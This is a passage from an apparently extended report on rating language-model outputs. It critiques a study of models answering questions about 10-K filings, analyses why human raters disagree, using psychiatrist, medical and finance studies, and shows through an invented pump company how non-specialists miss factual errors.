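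The paper's dates also raise doubt about how closely its description matches the procedure. According to the revised version, from January 2026, the models' answers were collected between August and October 2025, but the first version had already appeared in July 2025 with the same 66.4% win rate for GPT on questions about Microsoft.

If the raters did give one score to ten answers, the accuracy scores are hard to interpret. A 4 could mean nine correct answers and one serious error about where the company's revenue comes from, or ten answers with small slips. An investor would care a great deal about the difference. Two raters who noticed the same errors could also give different scores because they weighed those errors differently.

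### Which model came out ahead

GPT has the highest overall average in Mohsin's table. The bottom row below is from the paper. The other rows are recalculated by averaging the five raters' printed averages, which are rounded, so the last digit may be off by one.

| Criterion | GPT | Perplexity | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.11 | 3.94 | 4.05 | 4.21 | 3.65 |
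| Completeness | 4.12 | 4.11 | 3.93 | 4.18 | 3.84 |
| Clarity | 4.17 | 4.07 | 3.94 | 4.12 | 3.97 |
| Conciseness | 4.04 | 4.01 | 3.92 | 3.35 | 4.30 |
| Factual accuracy | 3.99 | 3.93 | 4.10 | 4.21 | 3.83 |
| All five criteria | 4.08 | 4.01 | 3.99 | 4.01 | 3.92 |

Mohsin names Claude as the most factually accurate model, with a score of 4.10, and describes Gemini as less factual because its answers were long and imprecise. But Gemini has the highest accuracy score in the table, about 4.21, so the text is wrong about what is probably the most important criterion in finance. Three of the five raters put Gemini first and the other two put Claude first. Gemini also has the highest scores for relevance and completeness, where the text favors GPT.

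GPT leads overall only if conciseness makes up more than about 11% of the total score, and equal weights give it 20%. Without conciseness, the recalculated averages are 4.18 for Gemini and 4.10 for GPT. Counting conciseness is arguably fair, since the prompt asked for concise answers. But equal weights imply that an investor would accept a one-point loss in accuracy for a one-point gain in conciseness, and we doubt that many would. Even with equal weights, only three of the five raters put GPT first. One put Claude first and one put Gemini first.

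The abstract of the July 2025 version ranks GPT first, followed by Claude and Perplexity. In the revised abstract, Mohsin instead concludes that no model consistently performs best and that the differences are relative tendencies under the tested conditions. The table supports this more cautious conclusion much better than the ranking.

### Questions that call for an analyst's judgment

Rating answers to some of the ten questions takes much more financial knowledge than rating answers to others. The table below shortens the questions, and its second column gives this report's assessment, not the paper's, of what each one requires.

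| Question | What the rater needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic goals for the next two to three years | Careful reading |
| 2. Competitive position, and the evidence for it | An analyst's judgment of whether the evidence is convincing |
| 3. Growth strategy | Careful reading |
| 4. Operating problems that the company does not spell out | Knowledge of what tends to go wrong in such a business |
| 5. The business strategy that fits the company best | An analyst's judgment of the alternatives |
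| 6. Number of business lines, and over-reliance on one | Counting, then an analyst's judgment |
| 7. Value proposition and main stakeholders | Careful reading |
| 8. What an investor should remember | Knowledge of what affects a company's value |
| 9. How clearly the company explains its business model | Mostly careful reading |
| 10. How forward-looking the description is | Mostly careful reading |

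An engineer can probably score answers to question 7 about as well as an accountant can, because the company states its value proposition in the extract. Answers to questions 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 are harder to score. Other finance researchers have used specialists for such material. Experts wrote the 565 questions about company filings in *SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025), including questions on risk assessment and financial insight.

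Question 6 shows the difficulty. Suppose a model answers that Apple has a balanced business, with phones, computers, tablets, wearables and services. An engineer who checks the extract may find all five in it and give the answer full marks for accuracy. But according to Apple's *FY24 Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*, the iPhone accounted for 51% of the company's sales in fiscal 2024 ($201.2 billion of $391.0 billion). An analyst would probably know this and mark the answer down.

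The percentage alone isn't enough to judge over-reliance, however. Services brought in another 25% of Apple's sales, and an analyst would ask how much of that came from iPhone owners. Nvidia (2025) reported a quarter in which data centers accounted for $35.6 billion of its $39.3 billion in revenue, or 91%, a far higher concentration than Apple's. Whether Nvidia is over-reliant on data centers depends on how many customers that revenue comes from and how easily they could buy elsewhere or stop buying.

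The raters could not count on finding such figures in the extracts. A 10-K has separate sections for risk factors, management's discussion of the results and the audited financial statements, according to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*. Mohsin used none of these sections. The Business section may mention dependence on a key product, but the rules leave companies considerable freedom. According to the law firm BCLP, companies once had to report on products above fixed revenue thresholds, but an amendment replaced this requirement with one to describe any material dependence, meaning dependence that is important to understanding the business. The amendment took effect in November 2020, according to the SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), so it applied to all 21 filings.

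The missing sections also matter for questions 4 and 8. To score an answer about unstated problems, a rater has to know which problems a company of this kind usually faces. An answer about what investors should remember may faithfully repeat the company's selling points, because the company wrote the description, and the SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of a 10-K. An engineer might reasonably find such an answer relevant and accurate, while an analyst might object that it omits what an investor would worry about.

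If missing expertise affects the ratings, its effect should be larger on questions 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 than on the other five, so a comparison of scores on the two sets of questions would be useful. The printed table does not break scores down by question, and if each rater gave one score per filing, no such breakdown exists.

### Without a panel of analysts

Mohsin did not have financial analysts rate the same answers. The bias from missing expertise is the difference between the engineers' average score and the average that analysts would have given, so it cannot be calculated from this study. It could be close to zero, especially for conciseness and clarity. On factual accuracy, engineers would score answers too high if they missed errors that an analyst would catch, and too low if they marked correct but unfamiliar statements as mistakes.

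The effect on the ranking is just as uncertain. If the engineers overrated every model's accuracy by 0.3 points, the scores would be too high but the order would be right. If they overrated only Gemini, a bias of just over 0.1 points would wrongly put it ahead of Claude.

Mohsin describes Gemini's answers as long and DeepSeek's as short. Gemini also scored highest, and DeepSeek lowest, for relevance, completeness and factual accuracy. Raters who could not check a financial claim may have taken detail as a sign of accuracy, but the ratings are also consistent with Gemini's longer answers being better.

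The study's automated measures can't replace the missing panel. Mohsin compared the models' answers with reference answers, and which model ranks first depends on the measure. Gemini is first on word overlap, Perplexity has the highest average similarity in meaning, and GPT wins the most head-to-head comparisons. None of these measures checks whether a statement is true. An answer can match the reference almost word for word and still name the wrong product as the company's main source of revenue.

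## What low agreement indicates

The engineers who rated answers about company reports had alphas close to zero, and their lack of financial training may partly explain this. Agreement also falls when outputs are similar, raters differ in severity, a criterion is vague, raters are careless or professional standards conflict, and these problems can affect accountants as easily as engineers. Each produces a somewhat different pattern in the ratings, so a researcher who keeps the individual scores can often narrow down the cause, although there may be several at once.

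### Outputs too alike to tell apart

If all outputs deserve about the same score, the expected disagreement is small, so a few inconsistent ratings are enough to bring alpha to zero or below. That is why alpha was about −0.05 in the skewed example, even though the two raters agreed on 90 of 100 answers.

The same thing happened in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from an invented user whose worries about online tracking grow into a belief that the chatbot is his ally against a conspiracy. Four trained psychology students rated how far each reply recognized a mental health problem, from 1 (the model treated the message as an ordinary question about technology) to 4 (it consistently treated the user's beliefs as a clinical matter).

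Alpha was 0.761 over all 449 replies. For individual models, it ranged from 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to below zero for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet the raters agreed most on those four models, for which their median score was always stage 1.

An agreement coefficient can be low because the outputs are too similar in quality. A researcher can check for this by counting how often each score occurs. If nearly all ratings fall into one or two neighboring categories and percent agreement is high, similarity is probably the cause. Recalculating the coefficient over a wider range of outputs, such as those from all the models together, then shows whether the raters can tell good outputs from bad when quality varies more.

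Some researchers deliberately have raters compare outputs of similar quality. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked experts to choose between two reports on the same question. They had already removed reports with evident factual errors or incoherent reasoning and kept only the two best, because easy choices would have been of little use for training their system. Disagreement about such pairs is weak evidence that the experts are poor judges.

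### Raters of different severity

One of the four students in the delusion study credited the models with more recognition than the others did, with an average score of 2.47 compared with 2.09 to 2.21 for the other three. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 between him and each of the others, and 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three. Sterna and colleagues used the median of the four scores for each reply, so one generous rater had little effect on their results.

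If the raters scored the same outputs, comparing their averages will usually reveal a difference in severity. An ICC(3,1) well above the ICC(2,1) is another sign. The researcher can then subtract each rater's average before comparing scores, or have every rater score every model.

### A vague criterion

The same students agreed much less on whether the model had told the user to stop talking to it and see a professional. Alpha for this yes-or-no question was 0.17. One rater answered yes for 38% of the replies and another for 6%.

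A difference in overall severity probably doesn't explain this gap, because the rater with 38% had one of the lowest averages (2.11) on recognition of the problem. When a rater is lenient on only one criterion, the wording of that criterion is the more likely cause. Here the definition required both a recommendation to get treatment and a recommendation to leave the chatbot, and Sterna and colleagues found that raters had confused the two.

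After the question was split in two, two coders independently labeled 43 of the flagged replies. Kappa was 0.90 for advice to limit or stop using the chatbot and 0.68 for advice to seek professional help. This is a large improvement, though the comparison isn't clean because there were fewer coders and a different set of replies. The same coder was stricter in all nine remaining disagreements, so some difference in severity remained even after the question became clearer.

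In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and three Ph.D. students (the researchers themselves). Here too, clearer instructions helped: clarifying an underspecified codebook raised agreement among people and between people and models. The texts that divided the students also tended to divide the models and the crowd workers. When such different raters disagree on the same texts, the cause is more likely to be an ambiguous text or rule than a weakness in any one group.

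A single agreement coefficient for a whole study does not show which criterion lowered agreement. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the votes on each criterion. Five language models answered nine yes-or-no questions about 4,699 sentences from commercial documents, such as whether a sentence expressed a mandatory requirement. Among sentences where at least one model answered yes, the vote split three to two, in either direction, 38.2% of the time on "Mandatory Requirement" and 23.3% of the time on "Perceived Quality". The researchers suggest that "mandatory" could mean required by law, by contract or by the way a system operates, and the instructions did not specify which.

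Raters can disagree even when the criteria are clear, if categories overlap and raters may choose only one. A sentence that advertises a product as ten times faster and intuitive to use fits both a performance category and a user-experience category. Of the sentences that fitted any category, 44.6% fitted at least two. Five procurement experts, who labelled a smaller set, disagreed most often over performance and user experience, splitting between them on 37.5% of the relevant sentences and on no more than 16.5% for any other pair. The raters need a rule for which category takes priority, or permission to choose both, because a better definition of "performance" would not resolve the disagreement.

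### Guessing where knowledge is missing

Missing knowledge lowers agreement only if raters give different ratings to the answers they cannot judge. Suppose two raters check 100 answers for accuracy, and both can judge the same 60, half of which are accurate. If each rater tosses a coin for each of the other 40, they will agree on about 80 answers and kappa will be about 0.60. If they both mark all 40 as accurate, they will agree on all 100 answers and kappa will be 1, even though they know no more than in the first case.

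*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tests AI systems that propose research questions in astronomy. Raters read the abstracts of later papers and decided whether each question had since been answered, partially addressed, posed by other scientists but left open, or not addressed. One non-expert stood out from the other raters, with a kappa of only 0.17 against a commissioned professional team on 90 questions that both labelled independently.

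The non-expert was the most lenient rater, finding relevant later work for 81 of the 90 questions, while the professional team found it for 66. Five language models agreed with the team at kappas of 0.17 to 0.26, but with the non-expert at no more than 0.10. A plausible explanation is that someone outside the field mistakes a paper on the same planet for progress on the question, while a specialist notices that the paper tests something else.

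Mao mainly blames the low agreement on the codebook, which did not specify how sceptical a reader should be before calling a question "substantially resolved". This explanation doesn't quite fit the counts, because both human raters labelled 33 questions "answered". They differed over whether a paper was relevant enough to count. The codebook may have been unclear on that point too.

The study used only one non-expert, so it can't separate the effects of missing knowledge from those of one person's habits. The non-expert had also helped create one of the systems being tested, although the labelling was blind. Professional annotators are not necessarily astronomers either.

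GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo had a kappa of 0.71, the highest of any pair in the study, but their agreement may largely reflect how rarely both used the label "answered". Each used it no more than four times in 90, while GPT-4.1 used it 25 times.

Mao also tested GPT-4.1 with a check that would work for human raters. The check paired each question with papers that the search had found for a different question, so the right label was almost always "not addressed". The model still reported relevant work for 18 of the 90 questions, compared with 67 when it was given the right papers. The equivalent for company reports would be to show raters an answer next to an extract from the wrong company's report and see whether they still call the answer supported.

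Letting raters choose "cannot judge" can help show whether low agreement comes from a lack of knowledge. If it does, both that choice and disagreement should be most common on answers that take specialist knowledge to judge, such as those about accounting. Raters don't always know what they are missing, however, so rare use of the option doesn't prove that they were competent.

### Carelessness

A careless rater skims the answer, misses a word such as "not", or clicks the wrong score. Unlike guesses, these mistakes also occur on outputs that are easy to judge.

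In the political science replications, crowd workers agreed with the Ph.D. students substantially less than recent language models did. Nakamura and colleagues had predicted this because crowd workers have less incentive to pay attention, but the gap could also reflect the students' training in political science. Crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that the students disagreed on, so part of their disagreement came from the texts or the rules.

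Fatigue can have a similar effect, though it need not lower agreement. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several language models in three rounds of changing tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. If everyone on a panel starts to trust fluent prose at about the same time, their scores may become more alike.

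The most direct check is to give raters some outputs twice without telling them. Rair and colleagues did this with their procurement experts, whose 500 sentences included 111 repeats. A rater who gives different scores to the same easy output is probably not paying attention. If the scores change only on difficult outputs, the rater is more likely to be guessing. Researchers can also plant errors that anyone would catch, such as the wrong company name, or compare scores from the beginning and end of a long session.

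### Incompatible professional standards

Knowledgeable, careful and consistent raters can still disagree because they have different ideas of what a good answer is. The most detailed example is *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a study of three psychiatrists.

The researchers wrote prompts from invented users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, which gave 360 responses. Three certified psychiatrists with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written it. Before scoring, they reviewed the rubric, scored practice examples and discussed their differences in a 90-minute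 calibration session.

Agreement was poor on every criterion. The last three columns show each psychiatrist's average score:

| Criterion | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
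| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Agreement is lowest for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response explains the limits of an AI system and when to see a professional. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 96% of those that A gave a 4.

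The alpha of −0.203 probably reflects the difference between the psychiatrists' usual scores. If one rater always gives a 4 and another always gives a 2, alpha is close to −1, even though neither rater's scores vary. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that some raters scored low when others scored high, but the counts don't support that, because psychiatrist C gave almost everything a 2 whatever psychiatrist A gave.

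After the psychiatrists finished rating, the researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A looked first at whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed responses that avoided active harm. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and so failed responses that were safe but cold. Psychiatrist C stressed that a response may suit one culture and be wrong for another, and that a chatbot has very little information about the user. C therefore gave high marks for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

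These are different standards, and C evidently applied one of them very consistently. The rubric also contributed to the disagreement. It defines a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as a clear statement of the chatbot's role with a referral where needed. A response with no disclaimer that stays within its role and recommends a doctor fits neither description. C could base a score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, though they concede it might. Revising the rubric to cover this case would be a fairly easy way to find out.

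The harm scores are harder to interpret. Jafari and colleagues take C's high averages to mean that C saw the most harm, in keeping with a strict outlook, but a 5 in the printed rubric means no foreseeable harm. Either C found the responses safer than the other raters did, or C misunderstood the scale and used it backwards. Most harm scores were also near the top of the scale, so the coefficients are probably low partly because the responses differed too little in harm.

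Disagreement was particularly wide on suicide and self-harm. The average distance between the three scores and their mean was 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Responses that might reinforce hallucinations were slightly more divisive, at 0.602, although the abstract describes suicide and self-harm as the most divisive category. Seven of the ten most disputed responses, however, concerned suicide or self-harm. The researchers suggest that the psychiatrists tolerated different amounts of risk and differed on how firmly a chatbot should direct a user in crisis.

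Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such conflicts are. The researchers also looked to the interviews specifically for explanations of the numerical patterns. Nobody rated the same response twice, so they could not measure how consistent each psychiatrist was. Even so, the interviews provide a check that no coefficient can, because if a rater can state a rule that predicts their scores, the disagreement is unlikely to be noise.

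Low agreement among non-specialists doesn't prove that missing expertise is the cause, and hiring experts doesn't guarantee agreement. The psychology students in the delusion study had an ICC(2,1) of 0.820 for recognition of the problem, while the psychiatrists' highest was 0.295. The students had a different task, with more clearly separated stages and more varied replies, so their higher agreement doesn't make them better judges. Financial experts may well disagree as the psychiatrists did. If an answer praises a company for borrowing heavily to expand, a lender may see a risk that it ignores, while a shareholder may find it sound.

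### The same score for different reasons

Raters can also agree on a score while disagreeing about the answer. Suppose two raters both score an answer about a bank 3 out of 5 for accuracy. One thinks a profit figure is wrong, while the other accepts the figures but finds the tone too confident. Every agreement coefficient counts this as perfect agreement, but a developer improving the model would need to know which rater is right.

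The psychiatrists' scores suggest that this is more than a theoretical worry. For B, scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.901, so B's score for boundaries was close to a second score for empathy. For A the correlation was 0.397. When A and B both gave a 4 for boundaries, they may have been rewarding different things. (C's correlation was 0.051, but C's boundary scores barely varied, so it could hardly have been high.)

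Oliveira and colleagues found that evaluators often confused correctness, relevance, consistency and groundedness (whether an answer is based on its sources). Researchers can check for this by asking raters to give a one-sentence reason for each score, or at least for a sample of scores. If raters keep citing one criterion to explain their scores on another, those scores don't measure the intended criterion.

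### Dropping the outputs on which experts disagree

Some researchers respond to low agreement by removing the cases that cause it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ICBCBench*, a benchmark of AI systems that write financial research reports. To test whether an LLM judge scores these reports as experts do, they had more than 30 financial experts score reports from five systems on questions in their own field. Most of the experts were analysts or researchers with over three years in the industry.

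The researchers then calculated ICCs and excluded samples with an ICC below zero, which they considered a sign of poor consensus. This left 36 samples from 25 experts on 15 questions. On these samples, the rank correlation between experts was 0.638, and the correlation between the LLM judges and the experts was 0.643. The researchers concluded that the judges agreed with the experts as much as the experts agreed with each other.

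The exclusion raises the agreement among experts by design. Suppose two experts rank five reports at random. Over many questions, the average correlation between their rankings will be 0. If a researcher discards every question with a negative correlation, the average for the rest will be 0.40. Li and colleagues filtered on the ICC, not the rank correlation, so we can't use this example to estimate how much of their 0.638 is due to the filter. Some of it probably is, and the figure describes only questions on which experts already agreed to some extent.

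Removing questions on which experts contradicted each other probably makes the LLM judges look better too, because a judge cannot agree closely with both sides. A figure caption nevertheless describes the 15 questions as randomly selected. The results support using these judges where experts broadly agree, but provide no evidence about questions on which they disagreed.

Careless rating might justify an exclusion, but an ICC below zero is a poor test of it, because the ICC can also fall below zero when five reports are similar in quality or two analysts apply different standards. Applying such a filter to the psychiatrists' ratings would probably have removed many responses about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage. Jafari and colleagues instead recommend sending the most disputed cases for further review.

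Researchers who have good reason to exclude a criterion, rater or output can report agreement with and without it. Sterna and colleagues published the alphas for all their criteria, including 0.27 for one they considered too unreliable to use. Excluding a rater who fails a check chosen in advance is also safer than excluding an output because raters disagreed about it.

The right response depends on which cause the checks point to:

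| Cause | Telltale pattern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs too alike | Nearly all scores fall in one or two categories, and percent agreement is high while alpha is low | Calculate agreement over more varied outputs and publish the score counts |
| Different severity | One rater's average is higher or lower on most criteria, and ICC(3,1) is well above ICC(2,1) | Have every rater score every model, or subtract each rater's average |
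| Vague criterion | Disagreement is concentrated on one criterion, and different kinds of raters split on the same outputs | Define the term, split the criterion, or add a rule for overlapping categories |
| Guessing | Disagreement is concentrated on outputs that need subject knowledge, and raters change their scores when these are repeated | Offer "cannot judge" and send these outputs to domain experts |
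| Carelessness | Raters contradict themselves on easy repeats or miss planted errors | Shorten sessions and exclude raters by a rule set in advance |
| Incompatible standards | Each rater is consistent and can state a rule, but the rules conflict | Choose the standard that suits the purpose, or report scores separately for each standard |

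## Judging factual accuracy without knowledge of the subject

Missing knowledge is likely to matter most when raters judge factual accuracy. A rater can tell whether an answer is clear or concise by reading it, but to judge whether it is true, they have to compare it with something they already know or can find out.

### Four steps in checking a claim

Suppose a model is asked about Halden, an invented pump manufacturer, and answers from the company's annual report: "Halden's revenue grew 12% to $840 million in 2024, with an operating margin of 18%. The company is turning growth into profit." All three figures appear in the report, but they describe only Halden's Water division.

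| | Water division | Whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2023 | $750 million | $2,550 million |
| Revenue, 2024 | $840 million | $2,600 million |
| Growth | 12% | 2% |
| Operating margin, 2023 | 17% | 10% |
| Operating margin, 2024 | 18% | 9% |

To mark this answer down, a rater has to notice what it claims, know what the terms mean, know where to check the claims, and weigh the evidence they find. People without financial training can make mistakes at each step.

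Some claims are hard to notice. The revenue figure is obviously checkable, but "turning growth into profit" sounds like commentary, so a rater may let it pass. The phrase implies that the company's profit rose, but operating profit fell from $255 million to $234 million. The most damaging claim is in the word "Halden's", which presents $840 million as the whole company's revenue.

Even specialists overlook errors they aren't looking for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts judged a model's answers to scholarly questions. Without prompting, only one to three of them mentioned any particular type of hallucination (content the model had invented). One expert caught a faulty citation because it got the expert's own name wrong. When the experts worked through a list of error types, five found invented citation details.

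The rater also has to know the terms. An engineer can look up that operating margin is operating profit divided by revenue. But if Halden states each division's profit before subtracting head-office costs, the 18% is not comparable with a margin for the whole company. Someone who has never read a company's accounts is unlikely to ask about those costs.

Next, the rater needs to know where to find the answer. An engineer might search the report for "840", find it in a row labelled "Revenue", and stop there, without checking whether that row covers the whole company or only one division. An accountant would go to the consolidated income statement, which combines all the divisions.

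If a model gives a company's revenue as $840 million and a rater finds both that figure and $2.6 billion, the rater has to decide whether the model made a mistake or used a legitimate narrower figure. An accountant knows that a company's revenue, without further qualification, means the revenue of the whole group. A non-specialist may accept the $840 million as correct.

A rater who fails at any of these four steps will usually find nothing wrong. If they complete each step 85% of the time, and the steps are independent, they will catch $0.85^4 \approx 52\%$ of such errors. Raters also sometimes mark correct statements as errors. For example, a rater who knows that companies pay tax may mark "Halden recorded a tax benefit of $12 million" as an error, although companies do record tax benefits. Most of the evidence below concerns missed errors.

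### Support in the text and truth

Raters asked to judge factual accuracy have good reasons to check faithfulness to the supplied text instead. The text is in front of them, the check takes a few minutes, and they can point to a passage that justifies their score. To check truth, they would have to decide what else to consult and whether to trust it. The study design may also encourage the substitution. Mohsin told the models to answer only from the extract, so an engineer could reasonably have taken "accurate" to mean "matches the extract".

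Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that raters have trouble separating truth from other qualities even when instructed to. Crowd workers marked errors in model-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The instructions told them to judge facts regardless of what the request said, and to use Wikipedia or Google. As an attention check, the researchers paired some requests with answers the same model had written for different requests. These answers were off topic but no more likely to be false, yet the workers marked more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters who form a bad first impression of an answer then expect it to contain mistakes. Some workers may also have treated a mismatch with the request as a factual error.

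Checking faithfulness is enough when the model was asked to report what a text states and the text is authoritative on the matter. For example, Halden's audited income statement is the authoritative source for the revenue Halden reported, so a rater can check the answer against that statement, including its headings and dates, without knowing much about pumps or finance.

Checking an answer against a supplied text is not enough when the text is incomplete, outdated or one-sided. If Halden calls itself the market leader, an answer that repeats this is faithful to the text, but a rater would need its competitors' sales figures to know whether it is true. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that a source cited in an AI-written research report can support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

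An extract can also make a false statement look supported. A careful reader of the full Halden report would see from the heading that the table belongs to the Water division, but may not be able to tell if the researchers' extract begins just below that heading.

Non-specialists can probably judge faithfulness well when the text is short and the rules are strict. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) had two people judge statements from model answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The annotators had to rely on the displayed text alone and ignore anything else they knew. They agreed about as often on the technical subject, anatomy (95.4% of statements), as on social media (95.4%) and *Alice* (96.1%).

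Most of that agreement was on statements that the text did support. The published coefficients imply that 34 of the 383 statements were marked as unsupported by at least one annotator, but only 17 by both. The annotators evidently found it much harder to agree on errors than on correct statements. There was also no separate answer key to show how often they were right.

### Errors in reading company reports

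The mistake in the Halden example is common. While building the benchmark for *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) analyzed how people misread annual reports. The benchmark has 2,967 questions on 495 reports from around the world, with six questions per report on matters such as total revenue, cash flow and business segments (the parts a company divides its operations into). Two people independently answered 46 of the questions, and the researchers settled disagreements by rereading the reports.

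Questions about business segments were the hardest. Companies divide their business in several ways at once, such as by product, region and type of customer, and people easily missed one. They also confused a segment's figures with those of the whole company, particularly when the table was in a subsection about a single division.

Other errors came from searching. Cash-flow figures often run over several pages, so a keyword search may find half of a table without its header or a footnote on the previous page. When asked for key financial figures, some people skipped the one-page summary at the front and went straight to the main financial statements, so they missed the measures that the company considered most important, such as organic growth, which usually means growth excluding acquisitions.

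Earlier work on the same benchmark found human accuracy of 82.8%, with unsupported claims in 2.8% of answers. Spörer regards this as a best case, because the annotators worked full-time for several weeks without time pressure and had instructions to double-check every answer. A rater scoring dozens of answers in an afternoon would probably do worse.

The best of the 20 models that Spörer tested, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 88.4% of questions correctly, and stronger models have appeared since. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, who had to find the right pages themselves, while the models' figure excludes questions where the search software failed to supply the necessary passages. Even so, many raters may now be checking models that read annual reports more accurately than they do.

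Spörer reviewed model answers that an LLM judge had marked as incorrect and found that the error was sometimes in the human reference answer. The review led to corrections of 67 incomplete reference answers and 15 with unsupported claims. The review could find such mistakes only where a model had given a different answer.

A rating can depend on the meaning of one term, as with a question about the business segments in Unilever's 2021 report. The reference answer lists five areas for strategic growth, such as skin care and plant-based foods. Most models apparently gave the three divisions under which Unilever reported its results, and only two of the 20 models received credit. An accountant might well agree with the other 18, because in accounting a segment normally means a part of the business that the company reports on separately. A rater who did not know this would have no reason to question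 the reference answer.

*FINQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared people with and without financial training, which Spörer did not do. It used questions that require a calculation from a company's earnings report, such as the change in the number of shares vested between two years. Eleven finance professionals wrote the questions. Two other professionals then answered a random sample of 200. Crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk answered the same sample, with two workers per question. Both groups earned $2 per question.

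The professionals answered 91% of the questions correctly, and the crowd workers 51%. Arithmetic was probably not the main obstacle, because 59% of the questions in the full dataset need only one calculation step, often a division or subtraction. Choosing the right numbers from the tables and text is harder.

The two professionals agreed on about 93% of the answers, and the two crowd workers on only about 60%. If agreement here means giving the same answer, at least nine percentage points of the crowd workers' agreement must come from identical wrong answers, because they were both right on at most 51% of the questions.

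Chen and colleagues measured how well people answer questions, so these results are only indirect evidence about engineers who rate answers. Engineers are likely to be more careful with numbers than the average crowd worker, and checking a calculation is often easier than producing one, but a model's answer can lead the rater to the wrong table. A direct test would have to show engineers and analysts the same answers with known errors.

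### Physicians with different experience

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in a medical study, *Human vs. artificial intelligence*. They took 70 consecutive questions about medication that health professionals had sent to Hannover Medical School's drug information centre in 2023. Each question had two answers, one written by the centre's staff and approved by a senior physician, and one from ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very outdated.

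Three physicians independently evaluated all 140 answers. The beginner had one year of professional experience, the advanced evaluator had four, and the expert, a clinical pharmacologist, had 23. The study included no evaluators from outside the medical profession.

| | Beginner | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a factual error in the chatbot's answer | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |
| Found a factual error in the centre's answer | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
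| Preferred the centre's answer | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |

The expert found the most errors in both sets of answers. But the advanced evaluator found fewer errors in the chatbot's answers than the beginner did, so the number of errors found did not rise steadily with experience. Each level had only one evaluator, who could have been unusually strict or lenient. The beginner was also training in clinical toxicology, which is closer to the subject than the advanced evaluator's general internal medicine, so knowledge of the subject may have mattered more than years of practice.

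The expert's higher error count is not necessarily more accurate, because the study had no agreed list of the errors in each answer. The evaluators also sometimes counted missing information as an error, so some of the extra errors the expert counted may be omissions that the other two noticed but did not count.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.486 for whether an answer contained a factual error, with disagreement about 43 of the 140 answers, and 0.943 for which answer was better. Broadly, the evaluators could reliably recognize the better answer without agreeing on what was wrong with the worse one, but the gap between the two alphas exaggerates this difference.

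The alpha of 0.943 depends on how one counts the choices. It matches a calculation that treats each of the 140 answers separately, as either "better" or "worse", which makes the two labels equally common. If each evaluator's choice between a pair of answers is counted once, 207 of the 210 choices favored the centre, and alpha falls to about −0.01 because nearly all the labels are the same. The raw count is easier to interpret, with all three evaluators choosing the same answer in 67 of the 70 pairs.

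The evaluators' choices may also have been influenced by knowing whether a colleague or a chatbot wrote each answer. The researchers had removed phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence", but the evaluators still recognized the chatbot's answers at least 98.6% of the time. Its answers were typically more than twice as long as the colleagues' answers. A dislike of AI advice could have produced high agreement on preference and also made the evaluators look harder for errors in the chatbot's answers.

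Two other investigators picked out the errors they considered most clinically important. ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A non-specialist might not notice the mistake, but anyone who looked up the name would find it within a minute. The main errors in the centre's answers were omissions. One answer did not mention that taking the blood-pressure drug ramipril with potassium can raise potassium in the blood to a dangerous level. Checking the statements in that answer would not reveal the omission, so a rater would need to already expect the warning to notice that it was missing.

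### Confident and persuasive answers

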